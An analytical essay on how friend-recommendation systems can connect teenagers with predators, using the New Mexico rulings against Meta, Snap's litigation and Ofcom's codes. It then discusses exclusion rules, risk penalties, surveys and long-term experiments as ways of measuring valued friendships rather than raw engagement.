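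Harmful contacts are also rare enough to have almost no effect on an average. Here are some invented results from an A/B test with 10 million users in each group, the size of Snap's larger tests:

| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New friendships with a conversation | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 | +5% |
| Harmful contacts among them | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Harmful contacts that somebody reports | 10 | 15 | +50% |

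A company that looked only at the first row would launch the new version. Subtracting the harmful contacts wouldn't change its decision, because the remaining conversations also rise by 5%. The company has to decide how many ordinary conversations one harmful contact outweighs. In this example, the new version does more harm than good if the number is above about 1,000. Most people would probably put it far higher when the harm is the sexual exploitation of a child.

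The company also has to notice the increase, and it knows only about the cases that are reported. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap as large as 10 reports against 15 would still arise by chance in about four tests in ten. A gap as large as 100 against 150, which the company would see if every case were reported, would arise by chance in only about one test in 500.

*Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026) makes a similar argument about social media in general: small effects on typical users can hide catastrophic effects on a minority. Lubin quotes a 2017 exchange in which Adam Mosseri remarked that 1.3% of Americans spending 30 or more hours a week on Instagram "sounds like a lot". The employee who had done the research replied that it was a judgment call whether the group was big enough to justify a response. Lubin testified as an expert for New Mexico in its case against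 Meta. The exchange is about heavy use rather than dangerous contacts, but dangerous contacts can also do severe harm to a minority while having little effect on typical users.

### What New Mexico alleged and what the courts decided

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms. The state alleged that Meta's recommendation systems actively directed children's accounts towards predatory adults (New Mexico Department of Justice, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). It also accused Meta of deceiving the public about safety and of designing its products to be addictive.

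A jury considered the deception claims first. In March 2026, it found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. To count violations, the jurors had to estimate how many under-18s in New Mexico had used the platforms but wouldn't have if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. The verdict therefore concerns what Meta told people and doesn't establish how friend suggestions worked.

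Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), dated 6 August, he ruled that Meta had contributed substantially to a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people, and to change its platforms in New Mexico for five years.

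In this ruling, Biedscheid found that Meta's features recommend vulnerable children's accounts to adult predators, and predators' accounts to those children, if the algorithms predict engagement. He concluded that recommended connections between adults and adolescents cause the most significant harm in sextortion (blackmail with intimate images), grooming and other exploitation. He left WhatsApp out of the order, largely because it doesn't recommend people or content.

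According to an internal Meta document from June 2019, "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". In internal tests that month, users who followed minors' accounts received suggestions for similar accounts. In an internal chat in October 2020, an employee wrote that People You May Know "was responsible for 80% of violating adult/minor connections".

These are serious warnings, but neither percentage shows how risky a typical suggestion was. We also can't tell whether teenagers made up a larger share of suggestions to groomers than to other adults, because the ruling doesn't include the figure for other adults to compare with the 26%.

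The 80% also has to be compared with the feature's share of all connections between adults and minors. If People You May Know produced 80% of those too, its connections were no riskier than the rest, just more common. If it produced only 40%, each of its connections was six times as likely to be a violation as a connection made another way. In both cases, the employee's figure means that changing this one feature could have prevented most of the violating connections.

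The ruling gives less support to the idea that a target for friend numbers caused the harm. Biedscheid found that Meta optimised its recommendation algorithms for engagement and time spent, for teenagers as well as adults. He cited a June 2023 presentation that described the ranking of content or accounts for teens as "especially driven by engagement terms". But he made no finding about growth targets for friendships and didn't identify the training label or launch metric behind People You May Know. Meta's later public description of Facebook's version lists predictions about requests and acceptances, which could produce the same failure without a target for time spent.

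The length of Meta's experiments may have made the problem harder to detect. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta commonly relied on very short-term experiments. A new contact can raise a friending metric within a day, but the company may not learn of the harm until months later, after it has launched the change.

### Meta's defence and the appeal

Meta denies that it neglected children's safety. In a statement, the company said that it works to keep people safe and has been open about how hard it is to identify and remove bad actors. It said the claims against it "misrepresent the facts" (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, Associated Press).

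Dangerous people are hard to identify, so some harmful contacts are likely despite a company's best efforts. That difficulty is a weaker defence of suggesting teenagers to adults they don't know, because a company can stop those suggestions without working out which adults are dangerous. It does need to know which users are teenagers, and Biedscheid accepted that this is hard, partly because a federal privacy law limits what information companies can collect from children under 13.

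Meta also argued that Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, barred the nuisance claim. Biedscheid disagreed because the claim concerned Meta's own designs. Fox Business' *Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts* reports that Meta's head of litigation strategy also objected that this case and a similar one in California threaten free speech.

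Some of Meta's other arguments at least partly succeeded. The company said the state was singling it out, and Biedscheid reduced the payment because other platforms shared responsibility. The state had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Biedscheid also found that social media helps people keep in touch with friends and family, and helps members of marginalised groups find communities they may lack offline. He credited Meta with significantly improving its protections for teenagers during the lawsuit. The figures about recommendations date from 2019 and 2020, so they may not describe the current system.

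Meta said in August that it would appeal. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Source NM that the process could take "months, if not years". If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period for its changes pauses during an appeal. A higher court could also overturn the findings.

Meta settled similar suits with 48 other states later that month, but Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* notes that New Mexico was not included. Meta says in its account of the settlement that it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences. If Meta does this well, it will have evidence about harm that it can't get from counting accepted requests.

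### The claims about Quick Add

New Mexico also sued Snap in September 2024. State investigators created a decoy account for a fictional 14-year-old, and the state alleged that Snapchat then suggested accounts dangerous for a child. Snap asked the court to dismiss the case and called the state's description of the test "patently false". Snap said the investigators had sought out and added suspicious accounts themselves, so the suggestions that followed did not show what an ordinary teenager would see.

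If Snap is right, the test is poor evidence of how often Quick Add puts teenagers in danger. A friend recommendation system learns from the connections an account already has, and few 14-year-olds would start with the ones the investigators chose. But the test could still reveal a real weakness, because some teenagers do add dangerous people, and a system that responds by suggesting more of them would increase the danger.

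Snap's main safeguard is a requirement for mutual friends. In September 2023, the company said that users aged 13 to 17 already had to share several friends with someone before appearing in that person's suggestions or search results, and that it was raising the number. This should screen out many complete strangers, but it doesn't establish that the other person is safe, because the mutual friends may be people like Alex, who accept almost everyone.

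Snapchat requires two people to accept each other before they can message. This rule protects teenagers who ignore strangers' requests, but not those who accept them. The teenagers who accept are in the most danger, and their acceptances raise the friending metric.

A Los Angeles trial that might have produced findings about Snapchat ended before it properly began. Two young women, aged 18 and 16, brought the case, and Meta settled with the 18-year-old during jury selection, which started in late October 2026. Snap settled with both women on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reported that Snap had also settled in January with the plaintiff in the first Los Angeles case.

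So neither case led to a verdict on Snap. Even a verdict in the second might not have settled the questions about Quick Add, because the plaintiffs mainly claimed that addictive design had caused depression, anxiety and eating disorders. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* gives endless scrolling as an example of the features at issue.

In its ruling against Meta, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court described Snapchat as the main platform criminals use for sextortion, citing testimony from the state's own representative. Snap was not a defendant in the case, and the court did not state how many of the sextortion contacts began with Quick Add.

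### Rules that limit the suggestion itself

Biedscheid refused to order changes to the design of Meta's algorithms. He thought the state's proposals were too vague to enforce and would probably violate Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech. But he ordered Meta never to recommend an under-18's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it. A court can check whether Meta has obeyed this rule without deciding how the rest of the ranking should work.

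Instagram can't suggest teenagers to adults they aren't connected to, but adults can still search for a particular teenager by name or username, an exception meant for family and friends. Adults also can't message under-18s they aren't connected to.

The rule about unconnected adults covers only suggesting teenagers to adults. Biedscheid found that Meta also recommended predators' accounts to children, but the order doesn't expressly forbid Instagram from suggesting adults to teenagers. On Facebook, a separate default limits teenagers' friends to other under-18s. The order also bars Meta from recommending under-18s' private accounts, apparently to anyone. Since teenagers' Instagram accounts are private by default, this could also stop most teenagers from appearing in each other's suggestions.

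Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published its first codes of practice on illegal content under the Online Safety Act in December 2024. Under the codes, services by default should not show children "network expansion prompts", which are suggestions to add connections, or include children in the prompts shown to others. The measure applies to services with a high risk of grooming, and to large ones with a medium risk, if they already have a way to identify which users are children.

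Under Ofcom's approach, platforms by default don't suggest anyone to a 14-year-old, including classmates of the same age. The platform doesn't have to judge which adults or teenagers are safe, but it misses many harmless introductions. The codes let children switch off the default after the service has told them about the risks, and they let a company protect users in another way if it can show that it meets its legal duties.

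All these rules depend on knowing users' ages. If a platform classifies a 15-year-old as 20, it will keep suggesting her to adults. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents. He ordered Meta to treat anyone it believes to be under 18 as under 18 until they prove otherwise, even if it can't estimate their exact age. This will protect more teenagers but wrongly restrict some adults.

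### Exclusion or penalty?

These are exclusion rules, which remove some candidates before the system ranks the rest. A platform could instead leave everyone on the list and subtract a penalty for risk:

score = P(friendship) − λ × P(harm).

Here λ is the number of ordinary friendships the company would give up to prevent one harmful contact. Suppose the system is choosing whom to suggest to a 15-year-old, and its estimates are these:

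| Candidate | P(friendship) | P(harm) | Score if λ = 10 | Score if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown adult | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.048 | −0.150 |
| Classmate | 0.04 | 0.000002 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

If λ is 10, the adult ranks first despite being 100 times as risky. The penalty changes the order only if λ is more than about 50. Even then, a different adult with a high enough chance of friendship could overcome the penalty, whereas an exclusion rule applies regardless of a candidate's score.

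A penalty also only changes the order of the list. A teenager who has just joined may have few other candidates, so the adult could still appear near the top. To prevent this, the platform would need to set a minimum score and leave out anyone below it, even if that leaves empty places in the list.

The larger difficulty is estimating P(harm). Blocks and reports provide some evidence, but many victims never file a report, and people who intend harm can adapt, as spammers do. An age-based exclusion rule doesn't require the platform to predict anyone's intentions.

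The advantage of a penalty is that it can preserve many more legitimate friendships. Suppose a platform makes a million suggestions of teenagers to adults they aren't connected to. These lead to 50,000 legitimate friendships, such as those between cousins or members of the same orchestra, and 100 harmful contacts. The platform could remove only the suggestions that its model considers riskiest, or it could remove them all:

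| Suggestions removed | Legitimate friendships lost | Harmful contacts prevented | Friendships lost for each further harmful contact prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 1,500 | 60 | 25 |
| Riskiest 20% | 8,000 | 85 | 260 |
| All (exclusion) | 50,000 | 100 | 2,800 |

The numbers are invented, but the last column would rise like this for any model that predicts risk reasonably well. Preventing the first 60 harmful contacts means giving up few legitimate friendships, but preventing the last 15 means giving up 42,000, because those contacts come from suggestions that look safe.

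Losing 2,800 suggested friendships to prevent the exploitation of one child still seems justified. Most of the cousins already know each other, and many would connect by searching. If half of the 42,000 pairs did so, the loss would fall to 1,400 friendships for each further harmful contact prevented. Some of the harmful contacts might also happen in some other way, which would raise that number again, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

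The case for exclusion is weaker when both people are teenagers. The risk is usually lower, and a teenager who has just moved to a new school may not know her classmates' surnames, so she can't easily search for them. A platform could exclude suggestions between teenagers and unconnected adults, and penalize those between teenagers. The penalty would also give some protection when the exclusion rule fails because the platform has someone's age wrong.

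## What could platforms measure instead?

Snapchat can ask Ana whether she is glad to have Ben as a friend. Several companies already ask their users questions like this, though the published examples concern news feeds, videos and dates rather than friend suggestions.

### Asking people about each other

In 2019, Facebook began asking users to list their closest friends. The company looked for patterns in the answers, according to *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019). Close friends tended to appear in the same photos, comment on the same posts and check in at the same places. Facebook used these patterns to rank close friends' posts higher in the News Feed.

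Shared photos and check-ins are useful because they suggest that two people met in person, which a count of messages can't show. But to use them, the company has to know where people were and whom they were with, and some users would rather not share that.

Meta now does this on a much larger scale. Its *Friend Bubbles* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen Facebook users whether they feel close to a particular connection in real life. A model learns to predict the answers from information such as mutual friends, past interactions and location, and every week it scores trillions of connections between Facebook friends. Meta could use these scores to check which of its friend suggestions had led to close friendships six months later, but doesn't say whether it does. It describes using the scores to decide whose likes to show on videos, in order to increase video engagement.

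Platforms can also use surveys more directly to promote engagement. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a question Meta wrote to predict retention, which asks viewers how likely they are to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. Adding the answers to a model raised its accuracy in predicting who would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether the video was worth the viewer's time left it at 78%. What people find worthwhile seems to differ from what brings them back the next day, so it matters which question a company asks.

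The dating app Hinge asks about particular introductions, which is closer to what a friend recommender needs. According to Hinge's *What is We Met*, a few days after two people exchange phone numbers, the app asks whether they went on a date and whether the other person is the type they would like to see again. Hinge uses the answers in later recommendations and promises never to show them to matches. People would answer a friend recommender more honestly if they knew their answers were private in the same way.

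In early tests, 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second, according to figures Hinge gave Engadget (2018). The share of pairs who both want a second date is the better figure to report, because a second date requires both people to say yes. If 72% of people want one, both people want one on between 44% and 72% of dates, depending on how often their answers agree.

Hinge's answers also come from a selected group, because the question appears to people who open the app, according to Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature*. People may stop opening it after a terrible date or after falling in love. Hinge also planned to look at app deletions and longer email surveys, according to Global Dating Insights' *‘We Met’ Gives Hinge Feedback on Users’ First Dates*, and an email can reach people who have stopped opening the app.

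A platform that recommends friends would have to wait longer than four days to ask users about a match, because a friendship takes longer to judge than a date. It should also ask about more than closeness, because a user could fairly object that it is none of Snapchat's business whether she prefers three close friends or 50 useful acquaintances. Asking "Are you glad to be connected to Ben?" avoids this paternalism, since Ana can say yes for any reason.

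Surveys are harder to game than message counts, but a product team could still raise the average by asking Ana about Ben just after he has sent her something funny, or by asking only about the friends she writes to most. Choosing both the friend and the moment at random prevents this.

### From a few thousand answers to everyone

Because a company can't ask every user about every friend, it can ask a random sample, train a model to predict their answers from information it has about everyone, and apply the model to the remaining pairs.

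Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives a worked example with videos. Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It collected thousands of answers a day and compared its predictions with them:

| | Old rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Videos picked as matches that really were | 48.3% | 63.2% |
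| Real matches that it picked | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos matched viewers' interests. Facebook would have been right 61% of the time by assuming that no video matched, slightly better than its old rule. In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, ranking with the new model raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.84%. Engagement also rose by 5.2%, so asking people what they want needn't reduce engagement.

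Many people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok corrects for this. A second model predicts how likely each person is to answer, and each answer then gets the weight

1 / P(answer, if asked).

Suppose Snapchat asks 1,000 people whether they feel close to a new friend. Half of them use the app daily and half only now and then:

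| | Asked | Answer | Say they are close | Weight per answer | Weighted total who are close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 500 | 200 | 120 | 2.5 | 300 |
| Occasional users | 500 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Without weights, the estimate is 52%, because 130 of 250 people say they are close. With weights, it is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The weighted estimate is correct if the occasional users who answered are typical of those who didn't. But if people are more willing to answer about a friend they like, 20 of the 50 occasional users might say they are close even though the true share is still one in five. The weighted estimate would then be 50%, and the company couldn't detect the error from the data. It would have to follow up with some of the people who didn't answer.

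Prediction error is another problem. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where one platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. Closeness may be easier to predict than opinions about posts, since Gilbert and Karahalios's model accounted for 53% of the variation in relationship strength. But their participants had known many of their Facebook friends for years, and a platform has much less data on a new friendship.

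A weak prediction can still improve a ranking, because it only has to be better than what the company used before. But the same prediction is a poor way to judge whether a change worked, because of Goodhart's law. A reminder to send messages, for example, could raise predicted closeness without bringing anyone closer. A company should use predicted answers to choose whom to suggest, but use real answers from both groups in an A/B test to decide what to launch.

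The predictions also raise a privacy problem that the survey alone doesn't, because a model will estimate how Ana feels about Ben even if she declines to say. A company that only wants to evaluate its suggestions can avoid this by keeping averages and deleting the individual answers.

### Better signals from the log

Companies will go on relying on logs, but some logged events are better evidence than a first exchange of messages:

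| Signal | What it may show | Main bias | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people make contact over several months | Lasting, mutual effort | Misses friends who talk elsewhere | Streaks and reminders raise it |
| Messages that people compose themselves | Attention to the other person | Close friends may need few words | Suggested replies can pass for composed ones |
| Contact that continues without prompts | A wish to talk | Favours people who already have the habit | Uncounted prompts raise it |
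| Unfriending | Regret, or the end of a friendship | Many people do nothing, or mute the friend | Hiding the button lowers it |
| Blocking and reporting | Unwanted or harmful contact | Many victims never report | Hiding the button lowers it |

To measure whether contact is lasting and balanced, a company could count the weeks in which each person started at least one conversation, from the second to the sixth month after connecting. Ana and her former landlord would score zero if they stopped talking once they had settled the deposit.

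Composed messages take more effort than likes or pictures of the ceiling. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe thought high-effort actions, such as writing a longer comment, improved retention more than low-effort ones. That isn't evidence about friendship, and length would be a bad target because Gilbert and Karahalios found that longer private threads went with weaker ties. Excluding empty messages makes more sense than rewarding long ones. To limit the intrusion on her privacy, Ana's phone could sort the messages and send Snapchat only a count.

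Platforms can't easily tell from their logs whether a notification prompted a message, but they could test this with an experiment. Snapchat could switch off reminders for a random sample of pairs for a month, without ending their streaks, and see who keeps in touch. Ana and the classmate who gets her pictures of the ceiling would probably stop messaging each other, while she and Ben would carry on. Continued contact wouldn't prove that she and Ben are close, but it would remove one of the main reasons to doubt it.

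Negative events give a company information that positive ones can't. Ignoring a suggestion is the weakest of them, since Ana may not have noticed Ben's name, while blocking someone is deliberate. Cunningham and colleagues found that people seldom use controls such as blocking, but their choices agree well with surveys and other measures of quality when they do. Yu and colleagues at TikTok say that negative feedback is rare partly because the options are hard to see, which is one reason they turned to surveys. After TikTok began ranking videos with a model of the survey answers, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

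A company that rewards designers for a low number of blocks has to leave the block button where it is, or they can meet the target by hiding it. It also has to count blocks by people who never accepted the sender's friend request. Otherwise, a version of the recommender that leads to many unwanted requests would look harmless as long as recipients refused them. Users can abuse these signals too, for example when a group of classmates all report a girl they dislike so that the platform stops suggesting her to anyone. Reports from unconnected people should therefore count for more than a burst of reports from one circle.

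### Predicting which friendships will last

Platforms can't easily wait a year to learn which friendships last, and economists and medical researchers have the same problem with slow outcomes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several early measures into a prediction of the later outcome. For friend recommendation, the index might be

E(closeness after a year | early measures, background),

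the average closeness after a year among pairs with the same early measures and background. The company learns this relationship from older friendships that it has already followed for a year. It then runs a short experiment, calculates the index for every pair, and compares the two groups.

Suppose that among older friendships, each extra point of closeness after one month goes with 0.6 extra points after a year, and each extra week of contact goes with 0.1. A new version of Quick Add raises closeness after one month by 0.05 points and contact by half a week. The predicted effect after a year is

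0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.08 points.

This is right only if the new version affects closeness after a year entirely through the early measures. Among pairs with the same early measures and background, which version suggested them must not help predict how close they will be, a condition statisticians call surrogacy. If the extra half-week comes from reminders that do nothing for the friendship, the real effect is 0.03 points.

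Athey and colleagues use advertising to illustrate the problem. Clicks may predict purchases when adverts are informative, but a clickbait advert gets clicks from people who don't want the product. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website helps, because people who clicked by mistake will soon leave. A platform could likewise evaluate its friend recommender on messages, survey answers and blocks together, so that a change would have to improve several measures at once to look good.

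The method also assumes that the past link between early and later outcomes still holds in the experiment. It may not if Snapchat's older friendships come from people's contact books and the new ones come from a search for strangers with similar tastes. Hidden causes are another difficulty. Outgoing people may both send more messages and keep their friends for longer, in which case getting shy people to send more messages won't make their friendships last. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to deal with this problem.

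The index can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme that researchers had followed for nine years. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. Six quarters of data were enough to get close to the true long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. The index may work less well for friendship, because sending Ben a message is less similar to trusting him than having a job now is to having one later.

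*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts agreed that short-term effects usually point in the same direction as long-term ones, and that an early measurement of an outcome is often among the best predictors of the same outcome later. This suggests that platforms could predict how close a friendship will become by asking about closeness after a month. In one exception, Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, and people spent less time on it at first but more after a year. One expert also warned that a team might notice that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and start sending notifications every seven days.

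The experts mainly discussed business outcomes such as retention and revenue, for which companies have long records. Even for these outcomes, few platforms have run enough long experiments to build a reliable index. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. A company with no record of how friendships turn out would have to start by running one.

### Recommending for retention

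Retention is the long-term outcome that companies already measure, and one company has tested recommendations designed to improve it directly. Wantedly Visit is a Japanese job platform where recruiters see suggested candidates and write to the ones they like. A match occurs when a candidate replies. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) found that candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while an extra match made little difference to those who already had several.

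The platform had ranked candidates by how likely they were to match, which sent most of the attention to people who were already popular. The new version raised the scores of candidates who had heard from fewer than three recruiters recently, as long as they had a reasonable chance of matching. The boost shrank each time a candidate appeared near the top of a list, to avoid creating new favourites.

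From 10 November to 8 December 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw each version. The odds that a candidate didn't log in during those four weeks were 4.3% lower with the new version, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. There were also 5.4% more matches with the new version, but that difference could be due to chance too. Many candidates appeared to recruiters in both groups, which makes the comparison less reliable. If the true effect is as large as the estimate, a test would need about 140,000 observations instead of 41,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

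The result is inconclusive, but the idea suits friend recommendation. Someone's second friend on Snapchat probably matters more to them than their two-hundredth, but a system that maximises the total number of friendships gives both the same weight.

Retention still doesn't measure wellbeing. On a job platform, a candidate who gets nothing but rejections and checks the site every evening counts as a success, while one who finds a job in the first week and stops logging in counts as a loss, even though the platform did what the candidate wanted. Similarly, Snapchat would lose activity if Ana and Ben became close enough to meet every week and stopped using the app. Hinge at least recognises that people can leave because a recommendation worked, and advertises itself as "designed to be deleted".

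### A test that would answer the question

A company could combine a large A/B test with a modest survey to find out whether a new version of its friend suggestions leads to better friendships.

A platform could randomly assign users to the old or new version of its friend recommendations, keeping clusters of connected users together where possible to limit interference. It would use its logs to count the friendships each version produced. After one month and again after six, it would randomly select some of these friendships and ask both people privately how close they feel, whether they are glad of the connection, and whether they were already in touch before the suggestion. Asking twice would separate friendships that last from those that only start well, and the platform could use the two sets of answers to start building a surrogate index.

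It isn't enough to compare the average answers, because a version could raise the average just by producing fewer friendships. The main result should be

valued friendships per 100 users = new friendships per 100 users × share that both people value.

With invented numbers, a version that looks like an improvement can turn out to be slightly worse:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| New friendships per 100 users | 50 | 60 |
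| Share that both people value after six months | 30% | 24% |
| Valued friendships per 100 users | 15 | 14.4 |

The survey should reach three other groups. People who received a request and didn't accept it can say whether it bothered them. Some users should answer about an existing friend, since Ana may be spending evenings with Ben that she used to spend with Carla. And the company has to survey people who have left the platform, by email or text message, since they may have left because of the people it suggested, or may still be seeing them. To respect users' privacy, it should ask when the test begins for permission to contact them later. Those who agree won't be typical of all users, but the comparison between the two versions will still be fair for them.

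How many people would this take? To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d in a share p, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

pairs. If p is 30% and the company wants to detect a rise to 33%, that comes to 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.03², or about 3,700 pairs in which both people answer. If 40% of people answer, and friends decide independently, both will answer in 16% of pairs. The company would then have to ask about 23,000 pairs per group, or 93,000 people altogether. Weighting the answers and assigning clusters both add uncertainty, so it would be safer to double this to about 190,000.

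That is less than 1% of the people in one of Snap's larger tests. At $2 per answer, a round would cost about $150,000. The company should also choose a few hundred of the people who didn't answer and try much harder to reach them, with a larger payment or a phone call, to learn whether they feel differently about their new friends.

Cost is a better objection to running surveys for every small change. Detecting a rise from 30% to 30.3% would take 100 times as many pairs, and large platforms run thousands of experiments a year. A company could keep using its present metrics for routine decisions and run the full test once or twice a year, on its biggest changes. If friendships with communication increase but valued friendships don't, the company will know that its routine metric no longer tracks valued friendships.

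The company should set its limits on harm before it sees any results. For instance, it might decide that the share of new friendships ending in a block within a month, currently 1%, must not rise above 1.05%. It should then require evidence that the new version keeps the share below that limit, since a small test can easily miss a real increase. Showing this with 80% power takes about half a million new friendships per group, which a large platform can get from its logs.

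No such test can detect a rise in the rarest and worst harms, so platforms should keep enforcing, in both groups, the rules that exclude candidates.
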